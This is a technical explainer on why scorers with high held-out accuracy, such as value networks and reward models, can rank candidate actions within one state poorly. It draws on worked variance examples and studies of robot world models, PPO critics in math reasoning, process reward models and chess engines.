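# Why a classifier with high held-out accuracy can fail as a reward or tie-break for choosing actions

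## State quality, action choice and what held-out accuracy measures

A learned scorer is a model that gives a number for how good a situation, action, plan or answer is. Its builders usually judge it by held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. A scorer can do very well on that test and still help little, or do harm, when a program uses it to choose actions.

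Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning* as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks. An agent interacts with an environment. The *state* is the situation at a given step, an *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the rule that picks the action. The agent receives numerical *rewards* as it acts, and its goal is to find a policy that maximizes their expected sum.

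The *state value*, V(s), is the expected final result if a given policy continues from state s. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected final result of taking action a in that state and then following the policy. Their difference is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest case, a single reward at the end of a task, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so V is the probability of success. In one example, an agent has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. When the agent is holding the dirty plate, the state value may be quite high because the policy often goes to the sink next. Going to the sink has a much higher action value than putting the plate away unwashed, but V can't distinguish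 the two actions because it is a single number for the whole state.

A state scorer can still choose between actions indirectly. The program tries each action or predicts its result, scores the state that follows, and takes the action whose successor state scores highest. But the successors of one state tend to look alike, so the choice depends on small differences between scores.

A scorer can play several roles in decision-making. When it is used as a *reward*, training adjusts the policy to increase its score. Other roles involve *candidates*, which are the actions, plans or answers that a program compares at one decision. A program uses a *tie-break* only when several candidates are equal on its main criterion. In *best-of-N* selection, it draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A *shaping term* is extra reward given during training before the final result is known.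 For example, potential-based shaping adds the change in the state's score from one step to the next.

### What a held-out test compares

Two common metrics for evaluating scorers are AUROC and explained variance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the true results. A scorer that always outputs the average true result gets 0.

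Both figures usually pool all the test data. In a test set with 1,000 situations and four candidates in each, two items drawn at random come from the same situation less than once in a thousand draws. Many test sets contain no such pairs because they record only the action that somebody took. A pooled AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well the scorer separates promising situations from hopeless ones. But the situation is already fixed when an agent chooses an action, so a good choice depends on *within-state ranking*, which is how well the scorer orders the candidates available in that state.

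The pooled comparison suits some decisions. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) deals with loan servicers, who rank delinquent borrowers and have money to help only some of them. Each borrower is a separate situation, so the servicer is choosing between situations. If helping each borrower would be profitable, AUROC measures a score's average value to a servicer whose budget is equally likely to be any size. A robot halfway through reaching for a cup, by contrast, has to choose between actions in the situation it is already in.

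Actions in the same state can differ very little in value. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, after training on the Atari game Seaquest, the average gap between the best and second-best actions was roughly 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. Small amounts of noise can reorder the actions when the gap is that small. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2025) that value networks used in language-model training, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, picked the best of five next steps at a rate close to chance for most of the run.

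In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between judging states and choosing actions. They used Cosmos Policy, a robot model that proposes a short chunk of movements, predicts the camera images that will follow and outputs a value for the predicted scene. After they fine-tuned the value output on 1,200 of the policy's own attempts at tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, its AUROC for final success rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.90. To test whether the value could also guide choices between actions, they saved the exact state of the simulator, ran each candidate chunk from that point and let the policy finish the episode several times. Among candidates the policy had sampled at the same decision, the rank correlation between value and success rate stayed within 0.05 of zero.

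This figure is near zero partly because the policy's own samples hardly differed (the robot's hand ended up a few millimetres apart), so there was little to rank. But the ranking was also weak among candidates that the researchers had deliberately shifted. They attribute this to the training objective, in which differences between states far outweigh differences between actions in one state. They also have some evidence that the model contained better information than its value output provided. A simple linear readout of the predicted future, fitted to outcomes within decisions, reached an average correlation of 0.19 over eleven RoboCasa conditions, compared with 0.01 for the value output.

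### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose values are probabilities of success, and a candidate's true value has two varying parts. One part is shared by all candidates in a situation and has a standard deviation of 0.30 across situations. The other is specific to the candidate and has a standard deviation of 0.03. The scorer outputs the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06. Both parts and the error follow a bell curve, which can't be exactly right for probabilities but simplifies the arithmetic.

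Because the variances of independent parts add, the true values have a variance of 0.30² + 0.03² = 0.0909. The errors have a variance of 0.06² = 0.0036, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.0036/0.0909, or 96%.

For the ranking, take two candidates and call the difference between their true values X and the difference between their scores Y. The scorer orders the pair correctly when X and Y have the same sign. If both are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, then

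P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

To prove this, we scale X and Y to unit variance and write Y as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of X. The points (X, Z) are then distributed evenly in all directions around the origin. X changes sign across one line through the origin, Y changes sign across another, and the lines meet at the angle arccos(ρ). The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each with this angle, so the probability of disagreement is 2·arccos(ρ)/(2π). The probability of agreement is therefore 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which equals the expression above.

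If errors are independent, the correlation between score and true value is ρ = τ/√(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values being compared and σ is that of the error. For two candidates from random situations, τ is √0.0909, or about 0.30, so ρ is 0.98 and the scorer orders 94% of pairs correctly. For two candidates from the same situation, the part of the value they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This reduces τ to 0.03, while σ remains 0.06. As a result, ρ drops to 0.45 and the scorer orders only 65% of pairs correctly.

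A scorer could improve on these held-out figures by ignoring the candidates. If it output exactly the common part, which is the same for every candidate in a situation, it would explain 99% of the variance and correctly order 97% of pairs from different situations, but it would not help choose between candidates. Training on squared error, the usual method for value networks, also favours predicting the common part, because 99% of the variance that the network could explain lies between situations. This example puts numbers on the explanation that Gao, Cao and colleagues give for Cosmos Policy.

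When the same scorer is used as a tie-break, the main criterion has already removed the candidates that differ clearly. If the true values of the remaining candidates have a standard deviation of 0.01, ρ is 0.16 and the scorer orders 55% of pairs correctly. The possible gain is also smaller. Always choosing the better of two such candidates raises the success rate by an average of about 0.6 percentage points over choosing at random, and choosing with this scorer raises it by about 0.1.

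Gao, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar decline in a real system. Their agent is a language model that plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and the scorer is its critic, the value network that the training algorithm PPO trains alongside the policy. At randomly chosen states, they executed each distinct candidate action and estimated its chance of success from three continuations. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs whose estimates differed. It ordered 53% correctly in the half of pairs with the smallest gaps between its two values, and 71% in the quarter with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one candidate succeeded all three times and the other never did, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly. Three continuations give only a rough estimate, so some of the apparent misrankings must come from errors in the estimates.

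Choosing actions with this critic still improved results. At every step, the agent sampled four candidate actions, tried each in a copy of the game and executed the one whose next state the critic scored highest. It completed 70.4% of its tasks, against 56.9% when it chose among the four by majority vote. Some of the gain came from spotting actions that immediately finished the task, but a control that did only this reached 59.5%. Pair accuracy gives a trivial pair the same weight as one where the wrong choice fails the task. Success depends more on the high-stakes comparisons, where this critic did best, and an ALFWorld task offers up to 40 steps at which to make them. A scorer with a pair accuracy of 57% can therefore still be useful.

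### Errors that all candidates share

The example also works in reverse. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.30, five times the earlier figure, but is identical for all candidates in a situation, perhaps because the scorer misjudges how difficult the whole scene is, explained variance falls to 1 − 0.09/0.0909, or about 1%. The ranking within each situation is still perfect, because the error cancels out of every comparison.

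Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, make the same point about board games. They note that a perfect value function with a constant bias would look inaccurate, but a player who always moved to the best-scored position would still play optimally. They therefore report value error separately from regret, the value a player loses by not choosing the best action. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) similarly observes that in complicated tasks a value function may rank the actions correctly even when its absolute values are inaccurate, and proposes learning only the ranking.

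Real errors will combine a part shared by all the candidates in a situation with a part that varies between them. If the total error is again 0.06 but nine-tenths of its variance is shared, the scorer orders 82% of the pairs within a situation correctly, up from 65%. Its explained variance is still 96%, and it orders 94% of the pairs from different situations correctly, as before, because these pooled figures depend on the total size of the error. The decision depends on the part of the error that varies between candidates.

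Other measures do capture differences between candidates at the same state. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) uses an AUC that compares a successful candidate with a failed one at the same state and counts a tie as one half. For language models, *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) subtracts the mean score of all candidates at the same point in the text from each candidate's score before pooling the data, which removes whatever the candidates share. It also reports the regret of the top-scored candidate, which reflects how much the choice affects the outcome.

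### From no help to harm

A ranking near chance explains why a scorer fails to help, but not why it causes a loss. Taking the highest of several meaningless scores amounts to a random pick, whose expected value is the average of the candidates. Gao, Cao and colleagues give a formula for how much of the possible gain survives noise. Under a Gaussian approximation, choosing by one noisy estimate per candidate realizes 1/√(1 + λ) of what a perfect choice would gain over a random one, where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true differences. They use it for noisy trial runs, but the algebra is the same for a scorer with independent errors. In the worked example, λ is 4 and the scorer keeps 45% of the gain; among the tied candidates, λ is 36 and it keeps 16%. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the noise grows but never turns negative, so a loss must have a further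 cause.

One such cause is that selecting by score replaces a better default action. In RoboCasa, choosing among the policy's own samples by Cosmos Policy's fine-tuned value output gave a success rate within one percentage point of the candidates' average. Gao, Cao and colleagues built a different pool on a second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, using the version of the model released for that family of tasks. The pool held the policy's own chunk of movements and six copies of it, each shifted by several centimetres along one of the robot's axes. Some shifted copies led to success in attempts that would otherwise have failed, and an oracle with access to trial outcomes gained 11 points over the policy's chunk. But the average copy was 9.5 points worse than the original. Selecting by the value output lost 8 to 10 points compared with executing the policy's chunk, and so did selecting at random. The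 loss comes from replacing a good default with a nearly random choice from a worse pool, and it does not require a scorer that systematically scores bad movements higher.

If a scorer does worse than random choice, its errors must favour the worse actions. A scorer can have such errors and still have high held-out accuracy. If the error in the worked example is minus two times the candidate's own part of the value, its standard deviation is still 0.06 and the pooled figures are the same as before, but the scorer ranks the candidates within every situation in exactly the reverse order.

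| Error of the scorer (illustration) | Explained variance | Correct order, different situations | Correct order, same situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, independent | 96% | 94% | 65% |
| 0.06, nine-tenths of the variance shared | 96% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.06, always against the better candidate | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| Same score for every candidate in a situation | 99% | 97% | 50% (coin toss) |
| 0.30, fully shared | 1% | 75% | 100% |

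A complete reversal is only a hypothetical calculation, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured a mild case in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* They also tested Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa, with eight candidates at each of 263 states. Choosing by the learned value did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random (95% interval from −2.97 to −0.31, resampling states). In 82% of the states every candidate had the same outcome, so the whole deficit came from the other 48 states, where it averages about nine points if all states count equally. Most of it came from one task, turning on a stove, and without that task the deficit was 0.77 points. Nobody has shown why the value output scored the stove candidates poorly. Gao, Cao and colleagues, using their fine-tuned value output on three RoboCasa tasks, gained 0.6 points over the average candidate. There is therefore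 some evidence that a scorer can systematically rank worse actions higher on this model, but it is weak.

When a program picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, the winner tends to owe part of its score to an overestimate, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. If the errors are independent and of similar size for all candidates, the winner's true value tends to be lower than its score but is on average no worse than that of a random pick. This no longer holds if the scorer makes far larger errors on certain unusual candidates than on anything in its test data. The more candidates the program draws, the more likely it is that one of these turns up and wins. A policy trained with the scorer as its reward can drift towards producing them routinely. Held-out accuracy does not reveal these problems, because it is measured on data collected before any search or training against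 the scorer. A tie-break is much less exposed to them, because the main criterion has already narrowed the candidates.

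## Value networks in mathematical reasoning by language models

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing solutions step by step. The usual training reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, so the training algorithm has to determine which steps of a long solution deserve credit. PPO (proximal policy optimization) does this with a value network, or critic. The state is the problem plus the partial solution, and the network predicts the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there.

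The basic credit for a step is the difference between successive predictions, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). A step that raises the predicted chance of success from 40% to 70% earns +0.3, and training makes the model more likely to write it. At the last step, the actual reward R replaces the next prediction.

PPO can also add the differences for later steps, with weights λ, λ² and so on, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, only the step's own difference counts. If λ is 1, all of them count in full and the predictions in between cancel:

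[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s_t).

The credit is then the final reward minus the prediction made just before the step.

λ determines how much damage a bad prediction can do. An error in V(s_t) is the same for every step the model could write at that point, so it doesn't favour any of them, and its average effect on the update is zero. The update multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by the credit, where π(a|s) is the probability of writing a in state s, so a constant error b contributes b·Σπ(a|s)∇log π(a|s) = b·∇Σπ(a|s) = b·∇1 = 0. The error only makes the updates noisier. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) uses this argument to explain why value networks tolerate inaccuracy better than learned rewards do. PPO also normalizes and clips its updates, so the cancellation is only approximate. But an error in V(s_{t+1}) can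 differ between the possible steps, and when λ is below 1, the network's ranking of the next states affects the credit directly.

### A good fit and a poor ranking

Kazemnejad and colleagues examined value networks while training two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems from the MATH dataset and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They trained each model first on worked solutions, then with PPO, using eight attempts per problem in each of eight passes through the data. To test PPO fairly, they searched over its settings and found that λ = 1 worked best.

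The value networks' explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 suggested that they were well trained. To check this, the researchers took partial solutions by the 7B model on MATH and had the model finish each one 256 times. They used the share of correct answers as the true value of each partial solution. The standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.03, which is small enough to reveal most errors in the network's predictions.

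The best-of-five test used these values. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the network gave its highest score to the step with the highest true value. The network did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing, and it improved only slightly during training. It also often gave high values to partial solutions that were almost certain to fail, and low values to good ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose only to about 65%.

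So the same network looks good on explained variance and poor at choosing the next step, as in the earlier variance example.

Reasoning steps are hard to rank partly because they often differ little in value. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have an advantage of about zero, and that a few steps decide the outcome. In one problem, the model had to find the vertex of a parabola. The two steps in which it completed the square had advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other steps had none. In another, the model was given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and had to find g(4). It started to compute f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4, and this step reduced its chance of success by 0.6.

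Near-ties make the best-of-five test hard, but they can't fully explain the result, because estimates from a handful of fresh attempts identified the best step with high accuracy on the same test.

### Why the networks miss the important steps

The network's errors grew as solutions got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps vary more and require it to generalize. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a related reason in *Segment Policy Optimization*. Each problem is in effect its own environment, and a network that sees perhaps eight attempts at each one has little data to learn what matters in it.

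Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether a critic's predictions rise and fall with a solution's chance of success. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and, at several checkpoints, estimated the true chance of success at nine points in each solution by sampling 128 continuations from each point. The critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, slightly worse than guessing. In one solution, the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only root. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. The test compares successive points in one solution, not alternative steps at the same point, but a critic whose predictions don't reflect the effect of a mistake will also have trouble scoring a step that avoids it higher.

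*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in two sample solutions. The critic's value did not fall at the step that contained the error. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that had led to it. The paper attributes this to the critic's objective, which is to predict the final result rather than whether the current step is correct. This explanation is incomplete, because the network has also failed to learn that objective. The chance of success drops at the mistake, as the 0.6 fall in the g(4) problem shows, so a critic that predicted the final result accurately would lower its value there.

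Shan and colleagues argue that part of the problem is that a standard critic reads the partial solution and outputs a number in a single pass. This allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, whereas working out whether a solution will succeed may require a long chain of reasoning. The supporting theory concerns constructed worst cases, so it doesn't prove that ordinary mathematics problems are too hard for a single pass, but their experiments fit the argument. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, with ten random seeds for each size, and the larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score had lower errors at every size and improved with size.

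They also measured how often each kind of critic gave its highest score to the best of several next segments:

| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic did better here than the one Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. With eight candidates, it was right 1.6 times as often as a random choice, so it could rank steps, but only weakly. Some of the difference may come from training, since Shan and colleagues train their critic on a fixed model before reinforcement learning begins.

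Estimating a value takes more than mathematical knowledge, because the value depends on which model will finish the solution. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5, a much stronger model, to estimate the chance that the 8B model would succeed. Even when given the 8B model's size and average success rate, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, against 0.051 for the trained reasoning critic.

### Replacing the network with fresh attempts

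A language model can restart from any point in a solution when given the text so far. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this to replace the value network in their method, VinePPO. The model finishes the solution nine times from each state, and the share of correct answers is the estimated value. The policy does not train on these extra attempts. The credit for a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and all the tokens in the step receive the same credit.

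The estimates are noisy but unbiased. A step that leaves the chance of success at 50% has a true credit of zero. With K fresh attempts per state, the standard deviation of its estimated credit is √(2 × 0.25/K), or 0.71 for one attempt, 0.41 for three and 0.24 for nine. PPO with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the same step even with a perfect value network, because the credit is R − 0.5 and R is either 0 or 1. When Kazemnejad and colleagues varied K on the 1.1B model, accuracy improved from one to three to nine attempts, and the larger values were also more efficient in total computing time.

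Estimates averaged from nine fresh attempts fell within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Most of these accurate estimates must come from states where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. An average of nine results is a multiple of 1/9, and the multiples nearest to a true value of 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by 0.056. Individual credits can also mislead. In a simple fraction-addition problem, two consecutive steps received credits of −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues judged neither to be a real mistake or insight. Noise from nine attempts could produce swings of that size.

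VinePPO nevertheless reached higher test accuracy than PPO and every other method in the study, with both models and on both datasets. The margin was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. Each VinePPO update took longer than a PPO update (583 seconds compared with 312 for the 7B model on MATH), but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time. For the 1.1B model, it needed about a third of PPO's time. VinePPO also avoids the 112 GB of memory that the value network and its optimizer take up when training a 7B model.

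Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute these gains to more accurate values. But the two methods also assign credit differently, since their PPO runs used the final reward (λ = 1) and VinePPO uses only the change in value across one step. These two differences are hard to separate in practice, because one-step credit is only as accurate as the values before and after the step. PPO worked best with λ = 1, which is consistent with the finding that differences between its value network's predictions were unreliable.

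Guo and colleagues also replaced the critic with fresh attempts, but ran them at the boundaries between longer segments of text. They ended each segment after a fixed number of tokens that the model had given low probability, because the chance of success is more likely to change at those tokens. On GSM8K, their method was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than both PPO and GRPO, a method with no value network.

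### Whether the value network made training worse

VinePPO's advantage over PPO shows that a better source of credit was available, but not that the value network did harm. Testing for harm requires a comparison with training that has no value network and no extra attempts to replace it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several solutions to a problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If PPO's network were steering the model towards bad steps, PPO should do worse than GRPO.

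| Study and starting model | Test problems | PPO with value network | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Other reasoning | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Other reasoning | 67.6% | 65.2% |

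The differences are small and go both ways. Shan and colleagues, whose PPO variant pretrains its value network, repeated their runs with several seeds and again found the two methods about equal. PPO learned faster at first and then lost its lead. On mathematics, then, the value network mostly did not improve results enough to justify using it, though it would be too strong to say that it degraded them. This matches the algebra for λ = 1, where a poor prediction adds noise but does not favour bad steps.

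Enough noise can still do damage. Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's solutions more varied. At 1.0, PPO training of the 7B model broke down, while VinePPO kept improving. They attribute the breakdown to the wider range of states that the value network had to handle. However, Wang and colleagues trained with PPO at the same temperature without a collapse.

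Wang and colleagues' programming experiment comes closest to demonstrating a loss in performance. PPO training improved Qwen3.5-9B on three of five benchmarks but lowered its score from 61.9% to 57.6% on LiveCodeBench and from 94.7% to 93.5% on HumanEval. Changing the critic's design and loss function raised the LiveCodeBench score to 73.1%, so the critic is the likely cause of the drop on that benchmark. But the experiment had no GRPO run, and the scores average repeated evaluations, which do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

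### A critic that helped choose actions

The critic that Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested in the household game ALFWorld was also poor at comparing most pairs of actions, and the median gap between its two scores was only 0.008. Yet choosing actions by its score for the real next state raised success to 70.4%, from 56.9% with a majority vote. This 13.5-point gain over 274 games had a standard error of 2.8 points.

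This critic and the mathematics critics all learned under PPO from a final reward of 0 or 1. But an ALFWorld task takes at most 40 actions, and its critic scores the state after each complete action. The mathematics critics predict a value at every token of a solution that can run to 1,024 tokens, few of which matter.

In ALFWorld, the next state includes an observation returned by the game, such as the contents of a cabinet the agent has just opened. In a mathematical solution, the next state is just the old text plus the step the model has written, with no outside response to show whether that step was right. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the observation matters by removing newly revealed objects from it before the critic scored the state. Success fell to 59.1%, only slightly above the majority vote.

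Access to the real next state helped the critic but was not necessary. When the critic instead scored predictions from a world model, a language model trained to predict the game's next observation, the agent completed 66.4% of its tasks. The predictions were almost always exact when the observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% were exact when the action revealed unseen objects. A plausible guess about the contents of a cabinet was apparently still useful to the critic.

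In these tests the critic chose actions for a fixed policy, whereas the mathematics studies mostly used their critics to assign credit during training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that the ALFWorld critic's comparisons were also useful for training. They took 8,042 decisions from new games, marked the candidate that the critic and world model preferred, and trained the policy towards it for one pass through the data, without any task reward. The policy's own success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, compared with 56.9% after the same training with majority-vote choices.

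The full method, WM-PPO, uses the fact that this critic ranks actions more reliably when the gap between its scores is larger. During training, it occasionally tries different actions from the same point and records the real outcomes. It then weights each comparison according to how often earlier comparisons with similar gaps were right. With a similar number of real steps in the game, WM-PPO raised success from PPO's 63.5% to 87.5%, and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, a harder text environment. These gains come from the whole method, which also uses the predicted values to train the critic.

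### Training on progress

Another response is to train scorers on what a step changes. In mathematics, these scorers are usually *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, whereas *outcome reward models* score only the finished solution. Many process reward models learn to predict the chance of success after a step, which is the step's action value.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring a step by the chance of success after it mixes the quality of the step with the quality of everything before it. Their example uses beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position scores higher than one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position, so the search drops the solution that was improving. They propose adding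 the advantage, the change in the chance of success due to the step, which they call progress, to the score. This can change the ranking of steps from different states, but it doesn't reorder steps from the same state if the values are exact, because their advantages are their action values minus the same constant.

For reinforcement learning, adding the policy's own advantage would be redundant, since the algorithm already uses it. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress by the chance that a different policy, the *prover*, would finish the solution correctly. A very weak prover fails from almost every state and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, so neither separates good steps from bad. Suppose two steps leave the original policy with success chances of 10% and 20%. If the prover is that policy with K attempts, and one correct attempt is enough, a success chance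 of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. With four attempts the chances are 34% and 59%, and the gap grows to 25 points. With 32 attempts they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In the experiments, provers with four attempts worked best for search. The prover's measure of progress must also broadly agree with the policy's own, or the extra signal will work against the real objective.

They trained *process advantage verifiers* to predict this progress and tested them on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the verifiers was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. As an extra reward in reinforcement learning, the verifiers raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the data. When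 they instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, keep the action value as the target but train on how the values should be ordered within a solution. Earlier process reward models classified each step separately as correct or incorrect. Li and Li derive the order by assuming that a good policy usually continues correctly from a correct step and is more likely to succeed from there than after an error. The chance of success after a correct step is an average over what may follow, including a possible mistake, so it rises if the next step is also correct. It falls as errors continue because fewer opportunities to recover remain. Correct steps should therefore score higher the later they come and wrong steps lower, with a large gap between the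 two groups.

The loss function penalizes departures from this order. Each training comparison is within a single solution, so recognizing that a problem is easy does not lower the loss. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the resulting model to choose among solutions sampled from Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised accuracy from 39.8% to 51.4%. But neither the training nor this test compares alternative next steps from the same point. The result shows better selection of complete solutions, which is an easier task than choosing each step.

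Wang and colleagues apply the idea of progress to PPO's critic. Each token changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The current odds are multiplied by how likely the policy is to write that token in solutions that succeed, divided by how likely it is to write it in solutions that fail. If a token is twice as likely in successful solutions as in failed ones, even odds become two to one and the chance of success rises from 50% to 67%. Their critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. Like a standard critic, it learns from final answers alone.

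With this critic, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4B model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8B model, well above GRPO in both cases. The critic's ability to predict the direction of change improved much less. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained both kinds of critic with the same loss, the new critic predicted the direction correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard one. Its predictions were also closer to the true values at every position they checked. At λ = 1, the credit is the final reward minus the predicted value, so more accurate value predictions probably account for a good part of the gain in mathematics accuracy.

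## Board games: tied winning moves and errors that cancel

In board games, strong search programs can calculate the value of a position almost exactly, and in some small games exactly, whereas researchers can only estimate the true value of a half-finished mathematical solution. Board games therefore make it easier to separate a scorer's errors from the quality of the moves it leads to.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to play chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, evaluate every position and every legal move for 50 milliseconds each. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), which the researchers converted into a win percentage:

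win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

They divided win percentages from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and its predicted win percentage is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities.

One version of the network predicts action values by scoring every legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest score. Another version predicts state values by scoring the position after each legal move, and the program plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest win percentage. When both versions learned from the same number of games, the action-value version played better, but it also had about 30 times as many training examples, one for each legal move. With equal numbers of examples, the two played equally well in a tournament, so a state scorer can choose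 chess moves as well as an action scorer can. The labels probably help, because Stockfish's evaluation of a position is far more precise than the single success or failure from which the mathematics critics learned.

The largest network, which predicts action values, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. The network's rating in fast games on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

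### Winning moves that all score 100%

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such cases 100%. The top bin starts at 99.2%, which the formula gives for a lead of about 13 pawns, so very large advantages fall in the same bin. A mate in two, a mate in twenty and a lead of two queens therefore have practically the same label. The network's scores for these moves still differ slightly, but the differences are mostly prediction error and carry little information about which move wins sooner.

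As a result, the agent sometimes played almost at random in won positions. In one game, the smallest network could have forced mate in three with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The agent has no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to another plan on the next turn. This makes the game longer, and every extra move could bring a mistake. If the agent had a 1% chance of throwing away the win at each move, it would win 97% of the time when it needed three moves and 67% when it needed forty. Ruoss and colleagues warn that it might draw or even lose such games.

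If the network's five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the agent breaks the tie by playing whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. A second rule handles repetition. A chess game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so the program resets the score of any move that would complete a repetition to 50%. The agent still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

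Ruoss and colleagues give no results without the tie-break, so we can't tell how many wins it saved. They say indecision may be one reason for the lower rating against programs, because people tend to resign hopeless games while programs play on. They also suggest that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They did not test these explanations.

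### Why a perfect win probability has the same defect

More accurate training would not remove the ties, because the true win probabilities are also equal. Suppose White has a forced win in position P and can choose among three moves. Move A leads to mate in three, counting A itself. Move B leads to mate in eight. Move C is a retreat that White has to take back, which returns the game to P two moves later.

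| Move | Win probability | Fewest moves to win | Value with a discount of 0.99 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.970 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 0.923 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.951 |

C has a win probability of 1 because White can still play A when P returns. A program that breaks ties by choosing C will choose it again each time P returns, so it will draw by repetition even though every score it uses is correct. A program that picks among the three moves at random has a 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, chance of drawing by choosing C twice, even if it plays perfectly after A or B.

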